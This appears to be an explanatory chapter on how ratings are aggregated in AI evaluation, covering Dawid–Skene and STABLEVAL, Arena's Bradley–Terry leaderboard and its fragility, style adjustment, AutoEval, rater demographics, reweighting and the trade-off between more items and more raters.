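Tests that compare aggregation methods need an answer key, so they favour factual tasks. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), for instance, uses about 16,000 photographs of lookalike animals labelled by 20 laypeople, and 1,000 music clips that 44 workers sorted by genre. Dawid–Skene has a good record on such tasks, despite its age. Braylan and colleagues cite three earlier benchmarking studies in which it was among the best methods across data sets.

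Weighting raters by reliability can have little advantage over majority vote when each item has few ratings. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated raters to label products, then trained classifiers on the combined labels. With three votes per product, the weighted method tied with majority vote in 29 of 30 comparisons. With seven votes, it scored 0.6 points higher on F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, and Dawid–Skene scored another 0.6 points higher.

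A method can also choose the right label but assign it the wrong level of confidence. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested for this on 39 data sets with human raters. They grouped labels by the method's confidence and compared it with the share of labels that were correct. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote, 13.6 for Dawid–Skene, 13.7 for GLAD and 12.5 for CrowdFM.

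The majority's share of the vote typically understated the probability that its label was correct. If ten independent raters are each right 70% of the time and split seven to three, the majority is right about 97% of the time, but its vote share is only 70%. Adding raters doesn't fix this. Singer and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, vote shares in a very large crowd can match the true probabilities only if raters are essentially always right.

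Dawid–Skene and the other models tended to be overconfident, as in the example of B and C's shared mistakes. Singer and colleagues corrected much of this with temperature scaling, which moves all the probabilities towards or away from an even split by an amount learned from items with known answers. It cut Dawid–Skene's average gap to 5.9 points but majority vote's only to 10.6. Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable, so it can't correct a wrong label.

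Bonagiri and colleagues instead use ratings to rank AI systems. Their method, STABLEVAL, estimates confusion matrices much as Dawid–Skene does, but keeps the probability of each category for an output rather than choosing one category. Suppose 100 of a system's replies each have an 89% chance of being unsafe. If each reply got a single label, all 100 would count as unsafe, while STABLEVAL would credit the system with the expected 11 safe replies.

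They first tested it on simulated raters, including adversarial ones. The table gives the typical error in a system's 0-to-1 score, calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

| Adversarial raters | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| 40% | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.074 |

Both models held up better than majority vote as the number of adversaries grew. One likely reason is that a confusion matrix can make a consistently wrong rater's labels useful, because someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues write that STABLEVAL consistently had a lower error than majority vote, but their results include exceptions. With three ratings per output, for example, STABLEVAL's mean squared error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority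 vote.

The rankings of systems stayed accurate even with 40% adversarial raters. Majority vote put 98.8% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 99.7% for Dawid–Skene and 99.8% for STABLEVAL. All three methods are vulnerable to raters copying each other, but none of the simulations varied how much they did so.

On real data, Bonagiri and colleagues measured how much the rankings changed when they used only some of the raters. STABLEVAL's benefit was clearest on MT-Bench, where 65 people had judged answers from six chatbots and pairs of raters agreed only 53% of the time. A chatbot's rank typically varied by 0.26 places with majority vote, 0.22 with Dawid–Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all the raters included, majority vote and STABLEVAL ranked the six chatbots in the same order, although the two methods' scores for a chatbot differed by up to 0.14. STABLEVAL's ranking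 was therefore more repeatable, but without an answer key the study couldn't show whether its scores were more accurate.

Majority vote did at least as well on the other three data sets. Two of them compared only two systems each, and all the methods ranked the systems in the same order every time. The third had two raters and 39 medical summaries. STABLEVAL's rankings were the least stable there, varying by 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for the other two methods.

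## How do pairwise votes become a ranking, and how fragile is it?

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) ranks hundreds of AI models using pairwise votes, even though a vote doesn't label either answer and each voter sees only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

Arena's users type their own requests and can declare a tie instead of choosing one of the two answers. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models, even if the user stays in the same chat. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard. Arena reports more than 82 million votes for the whole platform, which also covers images, video and coding.

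Arena doesn't count every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a limit on repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of votes when Arena tightened it in July 2025. It also describes a filter for users who ask the models who they are, which removed less than 4%. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted votes from these battles since May. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the leaderboard.

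### Scores from wins and losses

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model *i* a score θᵢ and assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that is one unit ahead wins 73% of the time. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that give this sum over all the votes its highest value:

log-likelihood = Σ ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_winner − θ_loser)) )

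This formula does not allow for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss.

Suppose two models, Ash and Birch, are compared in 100 votes. Ash wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win for both models, so Ash has 2 × 50 + 20 = 120 wins and Birch has 2 × 30 + 20 = 80. Ash's share is 60%, compared with 62.5% if Arena ignored the ties. Counting ties pulls the scores together, which makes sense if a tie means the models are equally good, but it may only mean the question was easy. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, 2025) found that draws were 37% more common on questions rated very easy and 35% more common on highly objective ones.

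Suppose Birch does equally well against Cedar, and Ash does too, so the stronger model has a 60% share in all three pairings. At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If we count a tie as half a win, Ash has 120 wins from 200 votes, Birch has 100 and Cedar has 80. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set Birch's score to 0. By symmetry, Ash's score is then some number *x* and Cedar's is −*x*, and Ash's wins give the equation

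100 / (1 + e^−x) + 100 / (1 + e^−2x) = 120

Trying *x* = 0.2 gives 114.9 wins and *x* = 0.3 gives 122.0. The answer is about 0.27.

| Pair | Actual share for the stronger model | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ash against Birch | 60% | 57% |
| Birch against Cedar | 60% | 57% |
| Ash against Cedar | 60% | 63% |

The fit misses all three results because the model gives each competitor a single number. If it scores Ash above Birch and Birch above Cedar, it must predict that Ash beats Cedar by more than Ash beats Birch. The model does even worse when preferences are circular. If Cedar had beaten Ash with 60% of the votes, all three would have 100 wins and identical scores, although none of the pairings was even.

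When the fit is imperfect, the scores also depend on which models meet most often. If Ash and Cedar had met 1,000 times instead of 100, with the same 60% share, *x* would fall from 0.27 to 0.21. Ash's lead over Birch would shrink by a fifth even though voters preferred Ash at the same rates. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a related problem in real data. Researchers tested several rating systems on votes they had held back and found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, which is used in competitive video gaming, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when those numbers were uneven.

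Arena tries to correct for this by giving less weight to common kinds of battle. In the example, that would bring *x* back to 0.27. But a few votes on a rare pairing then carry more weight, which Arena acknowledges makes the scores less certain.

### How much is a point worth?

Arena calculates its displayed scores, such as 1,527, by multiplying each fitted score by one constant and adding another. Readers need the multiplier to turn a gap in points into a win rate, but they can ignore the added constant because it shifts every score equally.

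Elo ratings in chess use powers of 10, so the chance of winning with a lead of *d* points is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Huang and colleagues instead write Arena's displayed score as 400 times θ plus a constant, with θ defined by the formula above, which uses e. Read literally, this makes the chance of winning 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), so the same lead implies a chance closer to 50%.

| Gap on the text leaderboard, 22 November 2026 | Points | Win rate in base 10 | Win rate in base e |
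|---|---|---|---|
| First place over second | 7 | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| First place over fifteenth | 34 | 54.9% | 52.1% |
| For comparison | 100 | 64.0% | 56.2% |

Arena probably intends base 10, since it compares its ratings to Elo's, and the point figures below assume base 10. θ is then multiplied by about 174 rather than 400, and Ash leads Birch by 47 points. Either base puts the models in the same order, and in both the leading models are so close that someone who compared the first and fifteenth on a single question would prefer the fifteenth almost half the time.

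### Taking out length and style

Voters may choose an answer because it's longer or has neater headings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that originally ran Arena, describes a way to separate this from the rest of a model's appeal. LMSYS added four measurements to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, the measurement is

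length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 scores 0.02, while 40 against 20 scores 0.33. After putting the four measurements on a common scale, LMSYS estimated a coefficient for each of them together with the models' scores:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ × length difference + …))

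The coefficient γ was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headings and bold text, so length mattered far more than formatting. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer whose relative length is one standard deviation above equal length would win 56% of the time against an equally good model.

The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th on the 2024 leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

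This method assumes that length and substance affect votes separately, which isn't always true. Suppose one model checks every question about painkillers for drug interactions. Its replies are longer because they include warnings that people taking blood-pressure tablets need. Voters prefer the replies for that reason, but the formula deducts the average advantage of extra length, regardless of what the added text contains. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go along with quality, for instance when an answer explains its reasoning, and that its analysis is only observational. It proposed randomized trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths.

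The formula also assumes that style affects everyone the same way in every kind of conversation. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it switched its search leaderboard to unadjusted Bradley–Terry scores while it investigated.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of length wouldn't settle whether to adjust for it, because a person who prefers a thorough answer, or one laid out as a list, hasn't made a mistake. The adjusted score estimates which model people would prefer if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted, while the unadjusted score estimates which they prefer given the answers as written. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may reasonably want the unadjusted score.

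Other corrections are easier to defend. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left in the new battles that began as one-model chats, and it added a term to the formula to correct for this. Position has nothing to do with quality, so correcting for it hurts nobody. Arena also corrects for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. In July 2026, Arena (2026) launched a leaderboard that combines preference with the factual accuracy of the answers, which preference votes alone can't guarantee.

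### Confidence intervals and rank ranges

Every score has some sampling error. For a model with *n* votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are known exactly, the 95% margin is about 681/√n points. That is 22 points after the minimum of 1,000 votes and 3.4 points after 40,000. Real margins are wider because the opponents' scores are uncertain too.

Arena used to measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recomputing the scores on many random resamples of the votes. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals much faster. Arena uses the intervals to calculate a rank spread for each model. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

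LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the open-source code behind the leaderboard, lists scores and intervals for the top ten models in an older public set of votes. This table shows five of those models, and its last column comes from applying the rule to all ten.

| Model (place by score) | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (1st) | 1,124.1 | 1,117.6 to 1,130.5 | 1 |
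| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview (2nd) | 1,097.9 | 1,082.0 to 1,113.8 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 (3rd) | 1,093.3 | 1,078.4 to 1,108.3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 (4th) | 1,079.4 | 1,072.9 to 1,085.9 | 2 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (10th) | 1,061.3 | 1,055.3 to 1,067.2 | 6 or lower |

First place is clear here, while o3 could be anywhere from second to ninth. The numbered ranking alone would hide that difference.

Rank spreads are less useful for comparing two particular models. Arena treats models as tied if their spreads overlap, so o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would be tied because both could be sixth, even though o3's entire score interval lies above Flash's. Overlapping score intervals can also mislead. The March preview's interval overlaps o3's, but the preview leads by 18.5 points. If their errors are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is about 17 points, so the lead is barely statistically significant.

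The intervals can also overstate the certainty of a whole leaderboard. With 427 models, about 21 true scores would fall outside their 95% intervals even if all the assumptions held. One assumption is that votes are independent draws from the population of interest, but the same people vote repeatedly on Arena, which lowers the effective number of independent raters.

### Deleting the most influential votes

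Huang and colleagues tested the leaderboard another way, by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first.

Trying every possible set would take far too long. Their method starts with the two models whose scores are closest across the cutoff, such as first and second place. For each vote in the data, including votes on other models, it estimates how much the gap between them would change if that vote counted slightly less. Surprising results have the most influence. If a model has a 95% chance of beating an opponent, a loss to that opponent moves its score about 19 times as much as a win.

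The method then deletes the votes that most help keep the leader ahead, refits the Bradley–Terry model on the remaining votes and checks whether the order has changed, so any reversal it reports is certain. The search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order, so a leaderboard that passes the check may be less robust than it looks.

In a public Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, deleting two votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. The top two models were preview versions of GPT-4, with version 0125 in first place and version 1106 in second. Both deleted votes were losses by version 1106 to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved into first place. Deleting three votes was enough to swap the models in fifth and sixth place.

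Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other votes and, for comparison, on sports results:

| Data | Deletions that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI votes | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
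| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI votes | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, whereas Arena's users ask whatever they like. That may have helped, but MT-bench raters often disagreed in the data Bonagiri and colleagues used. A simpler explanation is that the top two models on MT-bench, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were further apart than two versions of GPT-4. The study didn't compare experts and ordinary users on the same models and questions, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

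The basketball result also suggests that rankings are fragile more because the top contenders are close than because people vote carelessly. Deleting 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team, even though the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### What the two votes imply

The number of deleted votes needed to reverse the order of two models mainly measures how close they are. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and the better one wins 6,000. To reverse their order, you would have to delete 2,001 of its wins, or 20% of all the votes. If it had won only 5,001, deleting three would be enough. So the figure of 0.003% at the top of Arena's rankings doesn't mean that the rankings are mostly noise, and it doesn't measure the gap between first place and fortieth.

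Even a statistically clear lead can depend on a small percentage of the votes. With 10,000 votes, a lead of 5,100 to 4,900 is just beyond what chance would normally produce between equal models, and deleting 201 of the leader's votes (2% of the total) reverses it. With a million votes, a lead of 501,000 to 499,000 is about equally convincing, but deleting 0.2% reverses it. As a leaderboard collects more votes, it can detect smaller leads, which can be reversed by deleting a smaller share of the votes.

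Two votes are far too few to fit this description, so the two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied. Huang and colleagues found that removing a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, which supports this. The leader never changed in the other datasets, including the other Arena leaderboards.

Confidence intervals reveal many of these ties by letting a leaderboard rank several models joint first. But Huang and colleagues found that deleting 29 of the 57,477 votes could still bring another model into the leading group. Any sharp cutoff will have models near it, and a few votes can move them across. An interval estimates how far a score would vary with a new random sample of voters, whereas targeted deletion tests whether a conclusion depends on a handful of the votes already collected. Deletion doesn't require the votes to be independent, which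 is an advantage on a site with many repeat voters.

On the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by seven points. Its lead on software and IT questions is one point, based on 3,086,586 votes (Arena, 2026). A buyer would be wise to treat a one-point lead as a tie and choose on price or speed. Cheating, careless voting and companies publishing only their best results can distort a ranking further, but this fragility doesn't depend on them.

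### Predicting the votes

New models wait days for enough votes. On 30 July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which predicts a model's score in under an hour.

Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' past votes. To score a new AI model, AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from recent battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model gives each answer a number. AutoEval converts the difference between the two numbers into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer, and counts that probability as a fractional vote. It then combines the fractional votes with human votes on other models and computes the score in the usual way. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

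Arena tested the system by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicting the scores of models released later. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. The training data included no votes on the later models, so this is good evidence that past votes contain information about how people will receive new models. Earlier automated rankings had come close to this result. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments for 66 models.

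Two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about the order of the top models, because the correlation mostly reflects the easy distinctions between strong and weak models. With 40 models, reversing the order of the top eight and leaving the rest alone still gives a correlation of 0.984 by Spearman's formula, the most common measure for rankings.

Arena's results for pairs of models are more informative. Across more than 40 test models, AutoEval chose the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. So it almost certainly didn't make large mistakes like that reversal. When the scores differed by less than five points, the human votes couldn't establish which model was better, so we can't tell whether AutoEval chose correctly. Many of the leading models are that close together,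 so AutoEval is better suited to shortlisting models than to picking the best one.

The test also covered only about three months. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target", and a reward model trained on old votes could miss a change in taste until new votes arrive. The correlation doesn't show that users favour the right qualities in an answer, either. If they favour length over accuracy, a reward model that has learned this preference will predict their votes better than one that hasn't.

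## How much does the label depend on who rates, and how many?

AutoEval predicts the votes of people who use Arena. A hospital's patients might prefer a different chatbot, and another million Arena votes wouldn't show that. A consensus label can misrepresent a population because too few people rated the output or because the raters differ from that population. More ratings will fix the first problem, but in the second case they only make the label look certain.

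Suppose 30% of people in group X and 70% in group Y would call a chatbot's reply unsafe. The majority label then changes from "safe" to "unsafe" once Y makes up more than half of the crowd. Suppose also that the chatbot's users are 40% X and 60% Y, while its raters are 75% X and 25% Y. Then 54% of the users would call the reply unsafe, but only 40% of the raters would.

| Raters | 95% margin of error | Chance that the majority label is "safe" |
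|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 points | 68% |
| 25 | 19 points | 85% |
| 101 | 10 points | 98% |
| 1,001 | 3 points | over 99.99% |

Most users (54%) would say "unsafe", but most of this crowd would not, so adding raters makes the crowd's label more likely to misrepresent users. With 1,001 raters, the interval for the share saying "unsafe" runs from about 37% to 43%. It falls well below the users' 54% because the margin of error covers only variation between samples from the same crowd.

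The expected squared error has one part for each problem:

expected squared error = (crowd's true share − population's true share)² + p(1 − p)/n

Here *p* is the crowd's true share and *n* is the number of raters, so the error is 0.14² + 0.24/n. The two terms are equal at about 12 raters, and beyond that most of the error comes from the mix of raters. Thirteen randomly chosen users would typically get closer to the users' view than a million people from this crowd.

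### Safety ratings by background

DICES-350, a smaller companion to DICES-990, is better suited to comparing groups of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had 123 people in the United States rate all 350 of its conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. Since everyone rated every conversation, differences between the groups' ratings can't come from differences in what they saw.

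*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) compared seven statistical models of the ratings in both DICES sets. Ethnicity, gender and age influenced ratings in combination, and their influence depended on the conversation, for example on how harmful it was. Balancing a crowd on one trait at a time is therefore not enough, because a crowd that is half women and half over 40 could still include no women over 40.

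For the DIVE dataset, Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each of the 637 raters judged about 50 of 1,000 images, so each image received about 32 ratings, roughly one per combination. Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows how likely one rater was to give a higher score than another. If ties count as half, as they usually do in this measure, 50% means no difference.

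| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Woman scores higher than man | 55% | 52% |
| Black rater scores higher than white rater | 57% | 53% |
| Gen Z rater scores higher than Gen X rater | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are statistically significant but small. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a figure of 57% would mean that the two averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The difference between Black and white raters would then account for only about 1.5% of the variation in scores, and the rest would be within each group. This conversion is rough because a five-point scale doesn't produce a bell curve.

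Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 0.98 for men, 1.04 for women, 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters. But people of the same generation and ethnicity still disagreed a great deal. Chance-corrected agreement across all raters was only 0.24. If a group agreed with outsiders at that level, a ratio of 1.39 would raise agreement among its own members to 0.33.

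Groups of raters can differ little on average but a lot on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues looked for such images by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. They counted the images that the group would usually label unsafe and the others safe. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each differed from everyone else in this way on 24 to 28 of the 450 images that concerned bias, or about 6%.

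The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, since the researchers favoured images that had split earlier raters. Some reversals may also be due to chance, because each image has only about six ratings from each ethnic group. Resampling the same six people can't show what another six would think. Shuffling the raters between groups and repeating the count would show how many reversals chance alone produces.

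### Preferences across countries

PRISM, a 2024 dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one example that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a participant asked for the name of South Africa's president and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming his predecessor, Jacob Zuma. A different mix of countries would hardly change that result, but it could change the results for questions about religion or family life.

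PRISM averages 20 participants per country. Even if all 20 answered the same question, the margin of error for their country would be about 22 percentage points. D3code, a dataset of ratings of offensive text, has 4,309 raters from 21 countries, or about 205 per country. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used D3code and other datasets to study how many raters a project needs.

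Dividing raters by country may still be too coarse. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A modest change in the mix of respondents would change which view had more support, so a chatbot developer who asked for "Malaysian raters" could get either result.

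Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians whether chatbot answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. They randomly assigned three people to each prompt, so two could decide the majority, and they didn't balance the raters' backgrounds. They don't present the results as national opinion. Most prompts had several answers with majority support, which raises the question of whether there should be a single label at all.

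### Volunteers, paid raters and experts

Volunteers on an open platform decide whether to take part, and on Arena they also decide what to ask. Votes on Arena therefore concern questions that real people chose, but nobody controls the mix of voters. Arena's confidence intervals can't account for people who never visit the site.

Researchers who pay raters can recruit a set number from each group and check that they are paying attention, as Rastogi and colleagues did. But these researchers reach only people who sign up for such work, some of whom may secretly use AI to do it. Experts know the safety rules or the subject better, but projects can usually afford only a few of them.

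Experts and crowds often disagree, and neither is consistently stricter. In DICES-350, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. Only the expert said "unsafe" on 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did on 4%. But in a comparison by Rastogi and colleagues, raters trained in safety policy missed many images that DIVE's raters considered harmful, especially images involving bias. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) likewise concludes that experts alone would probably miss some safety problems.

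The two datasets aren't directly comparable. Aroyo and colleagues took a majority vote, while Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two harm scores and then the most common result. Rastogi and colleagues also didn't record the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of background.

When an answer can be checked, adding non-expert raters eventually stops improving the labels. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) cites a study of medical images in which labels from non-pathologists stopped improving at about six raters per image area. In the paper's own simulations, consensus rose as more raters with the same labelling convention joined, and fell when raters followed two conventions. A project can therefore raise its agreement figures by recruiting people who think alike, even if that makes the crowd less representative.

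### Reweighting the votes

If a project knows its raters' backgrounds, it can reweight their votes to match a target population. It multiplies each group's "unsafe" share by the group's share of that population and adds up the results:

reweighted share = Σ (group's share of the population × "unsafe" share within the group)

Suppose the crowd from the earlier example has 150 raters from X, of whom 45 (30%) say "unsafe", and 50 from Y, of whom 35 (70%) do. The raw share is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Reweighting to the users' mix of 40% X and 60% Y gives the correct share, 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54%.

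The correction makes the estimate less precise, because each rater from Y now counts 4.5 times as much as one from X. The margin of error grows from 6.8 to 8.2 points, so the project can no longer be confident that either label has a majority. The corrected estimate is still better, because without the correction the project would be confident in the wrong label.

Small groups make reweighting much less reliable. Suppose six of 20 raters from X and three of five from Y say "unsafe". The reweighted share is 48%, so the label is "safe". If one more rater from Y says "unsafe", the share rises 12 points to 60% and the label changes to "unsafe".

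Real safety datasets have groups this small. For the 13 multiracial raters in DICES-350, the margin of error on one conversation can be as large as 27 percentage points. DIVE has about one rating per image from each of its 30 combinations of three rater traits, so reweighting a single image's ratings by all three traits would mean using about one person to represent each group.

Partial pooling can make these estimates vary less from sample to sample, as it does for raters with short records, but it can also remove much of the difference that the project wanted to measure. Suppose four of the five raters from Y say "unsafe", and a model gives the overall average of 40% the weight of 20 ratings. Its estimate for Y is (4 + 8)/(5 + 20), or 48%, when the true figure is 70%.

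No weighting method can recover the views of a group with no raters. Reweighting also assumes that the people from Y who rate are typical of Y, which may be false if only its younger members sign up. And someone has to choose the target population, as with the painkiller reply.

### More items or more raters?

A project with money for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 1,000 outputs or 20 ratings on each of 50. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research article from March, recommend different choices for different goals. Their advice comes from *Forest vs Tree*, in which Pandita and colleagues simulated a comparison between two AI models that label items, as safety filters do:

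1. For each item, the simulation draws the probability of each label from a distribution fitted to real ratings.
2. It uses those probabilities to generate human ratings and the labels from model A, so A imitates the crowd perfectly.
3. It mixes the probabilities with random noise (30% in the main results) and generates the labels from model B, so B is worse.
4. It scores both models against the human ratings and tests whether A's lead is larger than chance would explain.

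They repeated this 1,000 times for each design, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between one and 500 raters per item. The real ratings came from DICES-350, D3code, a set of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, and two questions about 2,000 job-related tweets.

The best design depended mainly on the metric. Accuracy measures whether a model's majority label matches the human majority. Total variation compares the full split of votes by adding up the differences between the model and human shares for each label.

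Suppose raters call one reply unsafe by 55 votes to 45 and another by 95 to 5, and a filter predicts a 95% "unsafe" share for both. The filter has perfect accuracy because it matches the majority on both replies. Its total variation, the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual vote shares, is 0 on the second reply but 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 on the first. Measuring such splits takes many raters, since five are too few to reliably distinguish 55% from 95%.

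The table shows the smallest budget that detected A's advantage and the number of raters that gave the clearest result at that budget. Fewer raters may also have been enough.

| Data | Ratings needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Ratings needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
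| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, it was usually best to rate more items rather than collect more ratings per item. With a total of 2,500 ratings of simulated toxic comments, A scored higher than B in 86% of runs with one rater per comment, 56% with 25 raters and only 23% with 250. Pandita and colleagues explain that a majority vote cancels much of B's noise, which brings B's score closer to A's. Using 250 raters per comment also leaves only ten comments, so ties are likely.

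Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more than ten when the goal is to capture the range of opinion, and say about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, by Homan, Korn and colleagues, studies numerical ratings and also finds that adding raters often helps more than adding items.

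The advice to use more raters shouldn't be taken to the extremes in the table. At 80 raters per item, a budget of 500 ratings covers only six conversations. Six can be enough in the simulation because B's noise affects every kind of item. A real filter might fail only on drug interactions, and six conversations could easily include none. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or test their recommendations on new ratings, which their lab couldn't afford to collect.

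The simulation also treated ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many items and may be strict about all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings while preserving each rater's habits. For toxic comments, the total number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For DICES-350, a metric similar to total variation still needed 1,000 ratings in total, but the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100.

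This follow-up also weakens the advice to use one rater per item for accuracy. On DICES-350, accuracy now needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, whether or not the method preserved raters' habits. A project should therefore run the simulation on a pilot sample of its own ratings before choosing a design.

All these sample sizes address only sampling error. Both papers treat the human ratings as the correct answer, so 1,000 ratings from a crowd dominated by one group would identify the filter that best matches that group's judgments.

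### Pools of AI raters

AI raters can label thousands of outputs cheaply, but pooling them helps only if they make different mistakes. Liu and Hou (2026), in *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, had twelve small open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, sort pieces of research abstracts into five categories, such as "background" and "method".

| Rater or method | Correct labels |
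|---|---|
| Human crowd | 46.4% |
| Majority vote | 78.1% |
| Dawid–Skene | 78.3% |
| Best single small model | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Best aggregation methods | 84.0% |

Majority vote did worse than the best small model, while methods that gave better raters more weight slightly outperformed GPT-4. Liu and Hou's discussion implies that the pooled results include the human crowd's labels, so the models alone may not account for them. A second dataset of 12,277 texts used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, so a high score there means agreement with GPT-4, including its mistakes.

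Liu and Hou found that the models' labels didn't correlate strongly with each other and took this as a sign of useful diversity. But weak models often disagree because they are often wrong, and their mistakes may still fall on the same items. The models were right 68% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote among the twelve should have been right about 90% of the time, even if every mistaken model chose the same wrong category. The actual accuracy was 78.1%, which suggests that many of the mistakes were shared, although the human crowd's labels or errors in the answer key could explain part of the gap.

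One could test whether two models make independent errors by using items with known answers. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 9% of items. If both are wrong on 20%, the second model adds much less information than an independent rater would.

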